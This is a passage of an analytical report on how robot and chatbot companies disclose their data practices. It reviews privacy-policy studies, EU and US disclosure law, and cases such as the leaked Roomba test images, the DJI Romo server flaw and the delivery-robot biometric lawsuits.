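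Two researchers independently scored each policy from 0 to 3 on eight privacy principles set by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and then agreed on a final score. A policy scored 0 on a principle if it contained nothing in support of it or contradicted it, and 3 if its text was detailed and explicit. Dyson's policy scored highest, with 14 points out of 24, and the average was about 9.

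The companies did worst on limiting collection. Six of the eight scored 0, mainly because customers had to accept everything or do without the product. Developers of assistive robots described the same choice in interviews. No company gave specific details of the third parties that received data. Some said they would keep data "for as long as is necessary", and UBtech used "etc." when listing what it collected. SoftBank told users that it gathered dialogue to make up for weaknesses in voice recognition, which could mean sending people's words to companies outside Europe.

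These scores partly depend on how much detail a company discloses. A company that says it keeps recordings for ten years could score higher on some principles than one that deletes them after a day but doesn't say so.

*Your Robot Might Be Inadvertently or Deliberately Spying on You* (Eleshin, Iradukunda and colleagues) examined 20 US robotics companies, 11 of which made only industrial robots. Three had no privacy policy on their website. Sixteen of the other 17 explicitly obtained consent, but most companies counted visiting the website or buying a product as consent. About 75% of the companies shared data with third parties, 70% gave users no right to withdraw consent, and 80% didn't mention a right to deletion. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of companies only if the total is 20, so they probably include the three without a policy. Without those three, the last two figures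 would be about 65% and 76%.

An inspection of one humanoid robot, described in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), found no privacy policy, no way to give or refuse consent, and no light or sound to show that the robot was recording.

With vague policies this common in the industry, one company's vagueness is only weak evidence that it has something to hide.

### How chatbot developers describe training and retention

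Many robots now speak through a language model, so model developers' practices matter for robots too. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, including FAQs and other pages linked from the chatbots, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They labelled passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law and adding new ones for AI training. A second team member checked each person's labels.

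All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic had previously done so only with users' explicit permission, but switched to an opt-out in September 2025. The finding is least certain for Amazon, because its privacy policies didn't mention AI training and the evidence came from a notice in its chatbot's interface.

Other details were patchy:

- Only Microsoft described removing information such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.
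- Google and OpenAI discussed human review of chats for training. The others may also use reviewers, but their documents didn't make this clear.
- Meta wrote that it keeps information "as long as we need it to provide our Products", among other reasons. A user can't tell from this whether a chat will last for a month or for 20 years, because Meta decides what it needs.

King and colleagues seem to have had trouble with some of the documents. They write that Google offers no clear way to opt out of training and may train on uploaded images, but their tables record a clear opt-out and no training on images. These may be simple mistakes. But if the documents can be read both ways, an ordinary user has little chance of finding the right reading, especially when the information is scattered, as OpenAI's was across at least six documents.

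Business customers usually get better terms than consumers, since developers generally don't train on their data by default. An employee's conversations with an office robot may therefore be better protected from the model's developer than conversations with that developer's chatbot at home, but the employer may be able to read the office conversations.

Smaller companies can be even vaguer. Among the AI companion apps reviewed in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Linky and Nomi stated that they could use data for "any purpose". With that wording, users cannot rule out any use of what they confide to a simulated partner. The review also found it unclear whether conversations could be used as training data.

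### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A company with a high overall transparency score isn't necessarily open about its users' data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 AI developers on 100 indicators. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the index team prepared the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

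Some of the fall may be because the team rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. Most of the indicators have little to do with personal data, covering matters such as energy use, evaluations of the model's risks and protection for whistleblowers. Only a few directly concern what happens to a user's conversation. These cover which user data the company trains on, how users learn about this, and whether the company discloses a policy on retention and deletion.

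Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed enough to satisfy the retention indicator and Anthropic didn't. King and colleagues report that OpenAI kept some chats indefinitely, while Anthropic kept them for five years, or 30 days if users had opted out of training. The studies used different documents and methods, so they don't necessarily conflict. Together they show that a company can get credit for disclosing a retention practice that many users would like less than a competitor's.

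### Policies compared with network traffic

Readers can't tell from a policy alone whether it is true or complete. To check, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues recorded what 20 popular chatbots sent from a web browser (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). They opened a new account with each chatbot, typed "pregnancy test near me", and captured the traffic until the chatbot finished replying. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the conversation's address, and the account's name and email, including in encoded and scrambled forms.

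Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen shared the conversation's web address or another identifier with advertising, analytics or social media services. Three (ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt) sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors saw.

All 20 privacy policies mentioned purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight didn't name the outside companies that the researchers observed. ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt named some recipients but left out Clarity, which is arguably worse than naming nobody, since readers may assume the list is complete. Claude's policy was among the more specific, listing many of the website's outside companies and the types of data they received. During the test, Claude's website sent a keyword from the prompt, along with the user's name and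 email address, to Intercom, a customer-support service.

Some chatbots also offer private chats, which these companies describe mainly by how they affect storage, training and personalisation. Jazlan and colleagues found that no prompt or identity reached an outside company in any private chat they tested, a benefit the companies hadn't mentioned. The seller in Milgrom's model would have advertised it, so poor disclosure isn't always an attempt to hide bad news. Some of it is probably due to carelessness, or to poor communication between the people who build a website and those who write its policy.

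The study used one prompt and one browser, so it may have missed some sharing. It also couldn't follow data beyond the provider's own servers. Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, sent its Clarity data through a Microsoft address.

### Three products and the same questions

The table applies the questions a complete disclosure answers to Miko, a children's robot, and two chatbots, Gemini and Claude. The Miko column covers what the company writes about a child's voice in its *Privacy policy*. The chatbot columns are based on King and colleagues' 2025 reading and, for Claude's outside recipients, on the 2026 traffic study. Google and Anthropic may have changed their terms since.

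| Question | Miko | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is collected? | Audio, and a voice model that helps the robot with accents | Chats, uploaded files and voice | Chats and feedback |
| Why? | To recognise accents and the robot's wake word | To improve Google's products and machine learning | To train models, do research and study users' behavior |
| Where is it stored? | The voice model stays on the robot | No details of how chats are stored | No details of how chats are stored |
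| For how long? | Audio until it has become text | 18 months by default, or three years for chats that people review | Five years, or 30 days after opting out of training |
| Who receives it? | No third parties receive the audio | Human reviewers see some chats | Outside companies that the policy lists |
| What can users refuse? | The statements about voice offer no choice | Long storage, and training if they use temporary chats | Training |

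Miko's answers sound the most reassuring. The company says that its voice training "runs entirely on the Miko device" and that it deletes audio files as soon as it has transcribed them. A transcript contains the same words as the recording, so parents also need to know how long the company keeps the text.

The phrase "third parties" is also easy to misread. Under EU data protection law, a supplier that processes data on a company's behalf doesn't count as a third party. A company can therefore truthfully promise not to share audio with third parties even if a cloud service transcribes the audio for it. Nothing suggests that Miko uses the phrase this way, but a parent can't tell from the promise alone whether it does.

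Google gives Gemini users an unusually plain warning not to enter "any data you would not want a reviewer to see". But users can't know which chats a reviewer will read, so they can't tell whether Google will keep a particular chat for 18 months or three years.

Anthropic wrote that it "may process personal data in an aggregated or de-identified form" to train its models. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the company always removes identifying details before training or only sometimes does.

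### What European law requires

Three EU laws require providers to tell people about data or AI.

| Law | In force | What people must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Since 12 September 2025 | Before buying, renting or leasing a connected product: what type of data it generates and roughly how much, whether it can store data on the device or on a remote server, how long the data is meant to be kept, and how to access or erase it |
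| GDPR, the general data protection law | Since May 2018 | When a company collects personal data from them: who is responsible, the purposes, the recipients or categories of recipients, the storage period or how the company decides it, and their rights |
| AI Act, transparency rules | Since 2 August 2026 | That they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and that a system is reading their emotions, if it is |

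The Data Act comes closest to what most of Bell and colleagues' interviewees wanted, because buyers get the information before they buy. It also requires the provider of a connected service, such as the app that runs the robot, to explain beforehand whether it will use the data itself and whether it will let others use it.

However, the Data Act generally treats the person or company that owns or rents a product as its user. In the office example, the seller must inform the employer, but this rule doesn't require anyone to inform the employee. The rule also exempts most products made by independent companies with fewer than 50 staff and small turnovers, which would include many robotics start-ups. It mainly covers data that a product's sensors generate, and probably doesn't cover conclusions that software draws from those data, such as a score for how pleased someone looks.

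The employee therefore depends on the GDPR, which protects whoever the data is about. Callander, Ramírez-Duque and Foster (2024), in *Navigating the Human-Robot Interaction Landscape*, apply the GDPR's notice rules to social robots and recommend teaching users how to make decisions about their data as well as informing them of their rights. In their 2018 guidelines on these rules, European regulators say it is not enough for a company to state that it keeps data as long as necessary, and they advise against words such as "may" and "might". Much of the wording quoted above would fall short of these guidelines.

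The GDPR lets a company's privacy notice list categories of recipients, such as "cloud providers", instead of their names. But people have a right to ask a company what data it holds about them, and the EU's highest court ruled in January 2023 that someone who asks is normally entitled to the recipients' names. An employee could use this right to find out that Google and OpenAI receive their words, but only if they know to ask.

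The AI Act adds little about where data goes. A robot could satisfy the main rule by telling people that it is an AI, without telling them that it sends their conversations abroad. Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission's template for it includes data from the developer's own users. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. A user could learn from such a summary that a company trains on chats, but not whether their own were included.

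A single product can also be subject to several countries' laws. An AI toy, its cloud provider and its language model may each fall under a different legal regime, according to TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up*.

### What US law requires

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including those that break the promises in their own privacy policies. In three cases involving personal data and AI, it has made companies delete their algorithms as well as the data.

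A ban on deception is easiest to enforce against precise claims. If a company promises to delete audio after 30 days, keeping it longer clearly breaks the promise, but it is hard to prove that a company has kept data longer than it "needs". A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend the vaguer wording. Buyers in Grossman's model would be suspicious of that wording, but real users are often more trusting, so a rule that punishes only false statements may leave them with true statements that tell them very little.

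State laws go further. California requires companies to list the categories of personal information they collected in the past year, where they got it, why they use it and what kinds of third parties receive it. The state also requires a comprehensive privacy policy, and King and colleagues doubt that chatbot developers meet this requirement when important facts appear only in linked pages.

Illinois has had a stricter law on biometric data since 2008. Before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's facial geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. People can sue if it doesn't, whereas Texas leaves enforcement of its biometric law to the state's attorney general. A company whose robot recognises users by their faces would probably need a written release in Illinois. It might not need one if the robot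 only transcribed speech, because an ordinary recording of someone's voice isn't a voiceprint.

An official label could spare buyers some of this reading. In March 2024, the Federal Communications Commission approved the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for connected devices. The programme's lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, before the label had reached any products. Even if the scheme were working, the label would cover only security, such as passwords and software updates. A secure robot could still send every conversation to its manufacturer for training.

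### Legal notice and understanding

A provider can meet its legal duties even if users don't understand what it discloses. The median length of the 57 education-technology and related privacy policies collected for *ChildAI-Gov* (2026) was 24,800 characters, or roughly 4,000 words. A robot would need almost half an hour to read a policy of that length aloud at a normal speaking pace.

Length is only part of the problem. Among the 2019 robot policies, longer documents tended to score somewhat better, but Ecovacs's 3,750-word policy scored lowest. Shortening a policy could also remove important details, as Nissenbaum's transparency paradox suggests.

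One solution is to give people each fact when they need it. Chatzimichali and colleagues describe advice from European regulators to present notices in layers and to show the relevant part just before someone shares data. They give the example of an activity tracker that asked for separate permission as the user turned on each feature. *Privacy Notice Design for Humanoid Social Robots in the Home* (Shin, Zhang-Kennedy and Hu, 2026) argues that home robots should combine physical cues with interactive requests for approval instead of showing terms of service on a screen. For example, an office robot could turn its head away when its camera is off and ask people before it saves their stories for next week.

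Such cues would be easier to understand than a policy, but easier to fake. A robot can turn its head away while its microphone keeps recording. The long policy is therefore still useful even if few users open it, because regulators and auditors can compare it with what the provider does.

### Claims that outsiders can check

How far an outsider can check a claim depends mostly on where the processing happens.

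| Claim | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recognises speech without the cloud | Disconnect it from the internet and talk to it | It could store recordings and send them later |
| The website sends nothing to advertisers | Capture its traffic, as Jazlan and colleagues did | The provider could pass data on from its own servers |
| The provider deletes audio after 30 days | Have an independent auditor inspect its storage, backups and logs | The provider could change its practice after the inspection |
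| The company running the AI can't read the conversation | Run the model in a sealed part of a processor that proves to the user's device which program is running | Users must trust the chip's maker and whoever reviewed the program |

Auditing a robot's traffic is harder than auditing a website's. In a browser, researchers can see data before it is encrypted, but with a robot they may see only how much it sends, when, and to which address. These details can still help them check a provider's claims. If a robot uploads several megabytes whenever someone speaks to it, the claim that it processes speech locally is probably false.

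King and colleagues mention Tinfoil, a company that already sells access to language models run with sealed processing, the last method in the table. They also note that people can run models with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own computers, so that no company receives the conversation.

A provider with good practices can stand out by making a claim that customers can check, like the weight of the diamond in Grossman's example, because a dishonest provider can't safely copy it. For instance, only a company whose robot really works offline can safely invite customers to unplug the router and try the robot.

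Callander and colleagues note that robots gain computing power and can learn more when they use the cloud instead of processing all data locally. They suggest a compromise in which the robot keeps sensitive data and shares the rest. For a family at home, this could remove most outside recipients. It would do less for the office employee, because the robot belongs to the employer, and a manager with the password could read the transcripts without any data leaving the building.

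## Cases in which hidden or unclear data use came to light

Auditors look for gaps between what providers disclose about data use and what they do with the data. Most users hear about such a gap only when pictures leak, a customer sues or a journalist asks questions.

These cases involve different failures, which reporters often treat as a single problem. A provider can fail to disclose a practice at all, disclose it only in fine print that few users notice or understand, or describe its practices truthfully but protect the data so badly that the description is worthless. Clearer notices would help with hidden practices and fine print, but not with poor security. Corbett (2026), in *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy*, discusses Roomba images that ended up on Facebook together with a flaw that opened thousands of DJI vacuums to a stranger, and warns mainly about hackers, although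 nobody hacked the Roomba.

### Household images from test Roombas

Between 2019 and 2022, volunteers and employees ran development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum in their homes to collect training images. iRobot sent images to companies such as Scale AI, whose contractors label the objects in them. In one 2020 project, workers in Venezuela labelled pictures of home interiors and then shared at least 15 of them, including pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet, in online groups where they discussed their work. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) mentions groups on Facebook and Discord.

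MIT Technology Review obtained the screenshots and published the story in December 2022. Nearly a dozen testers then came forward, and the magazine's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) describes the agreements they had signed.

| What happened | What iRobot had written in the general agreement | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recorded video at home | That it captured video and images | None |
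| Outside companies received images | That vetted "third-party vendors and service providers" would process personal information | Fine print |
| People looked at the images and labelled them | That it used images for "machine learning and object detection", with no mention of people looking | Not disclosed |
| Workers posted the images online | That vendors would be "bound by strict confidentiality" | Failure to protect the data |

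The third row is the least certain. iRobot's spokesperson said that tests involving image labelling had their own, more specific terms, so some testers may have learned more than this agreement told them. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* guesses that testers didn't know other people could watch the recordings.

The agreement was about 1,300 words long and could be read in six minutes. One tester admitted to skimming it and missing the part about sharing video with a third party. But others who said they had read everything still didn't understand how iRobot would use their data. An engineer who reads "machine learning" knows that someone will probably label the pictures, but other readers may think that only a computer will see them. Some testers in the United States were also surprised that their data had gone abroad. The agreement warned only participants outside the US that their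 data might go to countries with weaker protection.

Shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures, iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, argued that the company needed such images to train its robots, and said they came from paid data collectors and employees who had consented, not from customers. The company said it had notified the people in the 15 images, but didn't answer when asked whether it would notify other testers.

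The testers' reactions are the only direct evidence on trust. Greg, a software engineer who had tested more than 50 products, called the episode "a violation of trust" and said he wouldn't buy a Roomba. Igor, who works in IT at a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the data collection responsibly, and mentioned a sticker on the robot about video recording. But he still objected to storage that let a contractor export the images.

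### DJI's Romo vacuums

When DJI, a Chinese drone maker, launched its Romo vacuum in 2025, it told buyers that the camera required two-factor authentication on first use, that video was encrypted during transmission, and that owners could turn video off. By the end of that year, the Romo also had several security certificates, including one covering personal data and privacy, according to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*.

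Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers, and then connected using the digital key for his own vacuum. About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded as if he owned them. According to Fortune (2026), he could have watched live video, switched on microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes.

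DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to DJI's broker, a program that sorts the vacuums' messages by topic and forwards them to each topic's subscribers. The broker should let owners subscribe only to topics about their own devices. It checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but not which vacuum was his, so he could subscribe to every topic.

DJI responded, correctly, that it had always encrypted the data. But encryption protected messages only on their way to and from the server, which passed them in readable form to anyone who had logged in. The storage location didn't protect owners either. According to TechSpot, DJI says it stores its data on servers in the United States, yet Azdoufal accessed it from Spain. Owners could therefore have been correctly informed about encryption and storage and still have been wrong about who could see into their homes.

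Azdoufal took the flaw to The Verge. *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (Hollister, 2026) describes a live demonstration in which his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 messages. Shortly before the demonstration, DJI's spokesperson had told The Verge that the company had fixed the problem. But the laptop was still receiving messages from thousands of vacuums, including a Verge journalist's review unit, because DJI hadn't applied its first patch to every part of the service.

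DJI writes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw itself in late January, that two outside researchers later reported it, and that it found no evidence of misuse. DroneDJ (2026) notes that this timeline differs slightly from Azdoufal's. Both accounts could be right if DJI found the flaw first and then announced the repair too early. The flaw is a reason to doubt DJI's ability. The premature announcement might also make people doubt its integrity, even if the spokesperson believed the repair had worked.

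DJI then took several steps that could restore trust. It paid a researcher a reward, apparently $30,000 to Azdoufal, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. DroneXL reports that DJI promised another researcher the same sum in 2017 for finding exposed customer data, then threatened him with legal action. DJI also commissioned a test of a newer model and its app, and the test found no serious weaknesses. The certificates from 2025 are a reason for caution about such results, because DJI describes them as covering the device, whereas this flaw was on the server.

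In October 2026, DJI introduced a Local Data Mode that lets the robot clean and avoid obstacles while keeping its data on the device. This setting would do more for owners than another promise, because data that never reaches a server can't leak from it, and technically skilled owners can check their home network for uploads. But *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that only the newer Romo 2 has the setting, so it doesn't help owners of the vacuums that were exposed. *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (Engadget, 2026) suggests that DJI may have had a recent US ban on foreign robots in mind, so the new mode isn't good evidence that customers had lost trust.

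### Staff who see through a home robot's cameras

1X, a Norwegian-American company, has been open about an intrusive practice. Its humanoid robot NEO can't yet do all household chores by itself, so employees wearing virtual reality headsets will control it during the harder ones and see the home through its cameras. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (July 2026) wrote that the first robots should reach American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month, with human operators still involved at first.

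Early buyers of 1X's robot must agree to let staff see inside their homes, according to Ynet's *NEO*. Chief executive Bernt Børnich says the company can't improve the robot without their data. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can decide when an operator may take over, have people blurred in the video, and declare parts of the home off limits. Børnich acknowledges that a security breach is still possible.

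1X itself disclosed this arrangement to journalists before the first deliveries, and none of these reports describes any misuse. NEO is therefore useful mainly for comparison with the Roomba. NEO buyers know that people will be watching, whereas many Roomba testers were surprised to learn this. But NEO buyers would also need to know whether 1X sends recordings to outside labellers and how long it keeps them.

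Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy advocate, told MIT Technology Review that the Roomba agreements left one person to consent for everyone in the home. Guests and children had not signed them. The problem is greater with a robot that an employee can steer from room to room.

Early sales of NEO will be a poor measure of trust. A buyer may dislike the cameras but want help with the laundry, and people who find the arrangement unacceptable won't appear in the company's figures. A deposit costs only $200, so it doesn't commit anyone to living with the robot.

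### Delivery robots accused of scanning faces

On 9 October 2026, two customers in Chicago filed proposed class actions against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, whose wheeled robots deliver food. The plaintiffs say the robots' cameras and laser sensors measured their faces and hands in three dimensions as they collected their meals, and that nobody told them or asked for the written consent Illinois law requires. They also say the robots scan passers-by (Oberoi, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*).

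Lawsuits allege that Coco shares data from its robots with OpenAI for AI training and that Serve licenses video and laser data to other companies for the same purpose. One lawsuit also alleges that remote operators could watch deliveries in real time (Neely, 2026, *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras*).

Both companies deny the allegations. Coco says that it has "not collected biometric data in Chicago" and so has never shared any. Serve says that its robots use cameras and sensors to navigate safely, and that it doesn't use the data to identify people. No court has ruled on either suit, so it is still unclear whether the companies collected biometric data without disclosing it.

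The dispute may partly depend on what counts as a scan. A laser sensor that helps a robot avoid people has to measure their shape to some extent, even if no software identifies them. A customer who sees a camera on the robot can guess that it is recording, but not whether the recording will later train someone else's AI. Serve's statement about identifying people does not rule out that use.

These customers had ordered through DoorDash and Uber Eats, so they hadn't chosen the robot's operator and may never have seen its privacy policy. Passers-by had even less opportunity to read it. The only evidence on trust is that two people decided to sue. They are seeking damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, so they have a motive besides lost trust.

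### New terms for an existing chatbot

A provider can also change a practice after users have come to rely on it, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it began training on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic published the change, so it was neither a hidden practice nor a security failure. But as with fine print, users who don't study the new terms may go on believing the old ones apply. Their trust may have been warranted when they signed up, but they now have to opt out to keep the protection they had. The number of people who opted out would help show how users reacted, but King and colleagues, who recorded the change, studied companies' documents, not users' choices.

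### Blame for the machine, the manufacturer or the contractor

The Roomba testers blamed iRobot. Greg asked where the company's accountability was, and another tester complained that it had given its "most intimate work to the lowest bidder." Workers for the contractor, Scale AI, had posted the pictures, but the testers had made their agreement with iRobot, which chose the contractor. By dropping Scale AI, iRobot treated the contractor as at least part of the problem, but Angle defended the practice of sending images out.

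None of the testers quoted by the magazine blamed the vacuum. One had liked the test model so much that he bought a Roomba. This fits the view that people feel betrayed by people, not machines, and Söllner's view that people trust a product and its provider for different reasons. However, a vacuum has no face or voice that might make someone feel let down by it, so the testers' reactions can't show how an employee would feel about a coaching robot that had listened sympathetically for months.

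Commentators disagreed about what was to blame for the Romo flaw. DroneXL blamed DJI's careless control over access to its servers and compared the case with the 2017 incident. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, blamed connected devices in general, which he called "horribly insecure". OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributed the exposure to a malfunctioning AI system. That description is misleading, because the vacuums navigated and cleaned as designed, and the exposure resulted from DJI's failure to limit who could connect to them.

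With NEO, the machine and the provider are not fully separate, because an employee will sometimes control the robot's movements. If that employee pauses to look at a letter on the kitchen table, the owner has a complaint against a person but sees only the robot. Sundar and Nass found that people tend to respond to the machine in front of them. Owners may therefore need a clear signal when an operator is present, even if they agreed to the arrangement months earlier.

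### Sales, settings and surveys after exposure

None of the reports on these cases includes a survey of users' trust before and after the exposure, or counts of complaints or changed settings. Keller (2026), in *Unauthorised persons had access to new DJI vacuum robots*, writes that damage to DJI's image remains, but gives no figures. He or she may be right, but this is one journalist's judgement, written within days of the news.

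The market research firm IDC (2025) counted 6.17 million smart vacuums shipped worldwide across all brands in the second quarter of 2025, 20.5% more than a year earlier. People kept buying robot vacuums after the Roomba pictures came out, but many buyers may never have heard of the pictures, and those who had could choose another brand or a model without a camera. The figures also predate the Romo flaw.

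iRobot's own position is no easier to interpret. In the first quarter of 2025, it ranked fifth with 9.3% of shipments, according to another IDC (2025) release, and Fortune has since described the company as bankrupt. It would be tempting to attribute this to lost trust. But the market leader, Roborock, had increased its shipments by 50.7% in a year, and a company can lose customers to a strong competitor without losing their trust. Nothing in these figures connects iRobot's decline to the pictures.

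The providers themselves could measure trust more directly. DJI's servers may well record how many Romo owners have disabled the video function. Suppose 10% had done so before the flaw became public and 25% had done so a month later, while the figure for a rival's camera vacuums rose from 10% to 15%. Subtracting the rival's rise from DJI's gives an estimated effect of 10 percentage points:

(25 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 10

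Even this would probably be an underestimate. Kelly Martin and colleagues found that a data breach at one company could affect its rivals, so some of the rival's five points might be a reaction to DJI's flaw. The measure would also miss owners who had lost trust in DJI but still wanted to check on their dog. Researchers would need to ask owners separately about their trust in the vacuum and in the company, and ideally would have asked the same people before anything went wrong.

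### Why some practices become cases and others don't

Each of these stories became public for a reason unrelated to how common the practice is. The Roomba pictures came out because workers shared them and someone passed screenshots to a magazine. The Romo flaw came out because an owner who wanted to play with his vacuum found it and alerted a journalist. Neely points out that the delivery robot lawsuits are in Illinois because the state's law lets individuals sue over biometric data. Customers in another state might be treated the same way and never learn of it. Igor, the Roomba tester, thought that public shaming "catches just a small percentage of what's out there."

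Shocking practices are also more likely to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 hidden practices, ten are shocking and each have a 50% chance of being exposed, while the other 990 are dull and each have a 1% chance. On average, five shocking practices and about ten dull ones would become public. About a third of the known cases would then be shocking, although only 1% of all hidden practices are. Known cases can therefore make hidden data use look both rarer and more dramatic than it is.

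The people quoted in news stories are also a selected group. The Roomba testers contacted a magazine because they were upset, and those who didn't mind had little reason to. Others may have been upset but kept quiet because they had signed nondisclosure agreements, which is why Greg gave only his first name. If 1,000 people had tested the robots, a dozen complaints would come from about 1% of them, but the other 99% could include people who were content, people who kept quiet and people who never saw the story. Anger reported in the press therefore can't be used to estimate how much users trust a product or company.

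This selection also matters for the office robot. A picture from a bathroom attracts attention at once, but a manager can quietly read coaching transcripts without leaving anything for a stranger to post online. The employee might notice only that a colleague who had confided in the robot didn't get a promotion, and would have no way to find out whether the two were connected.
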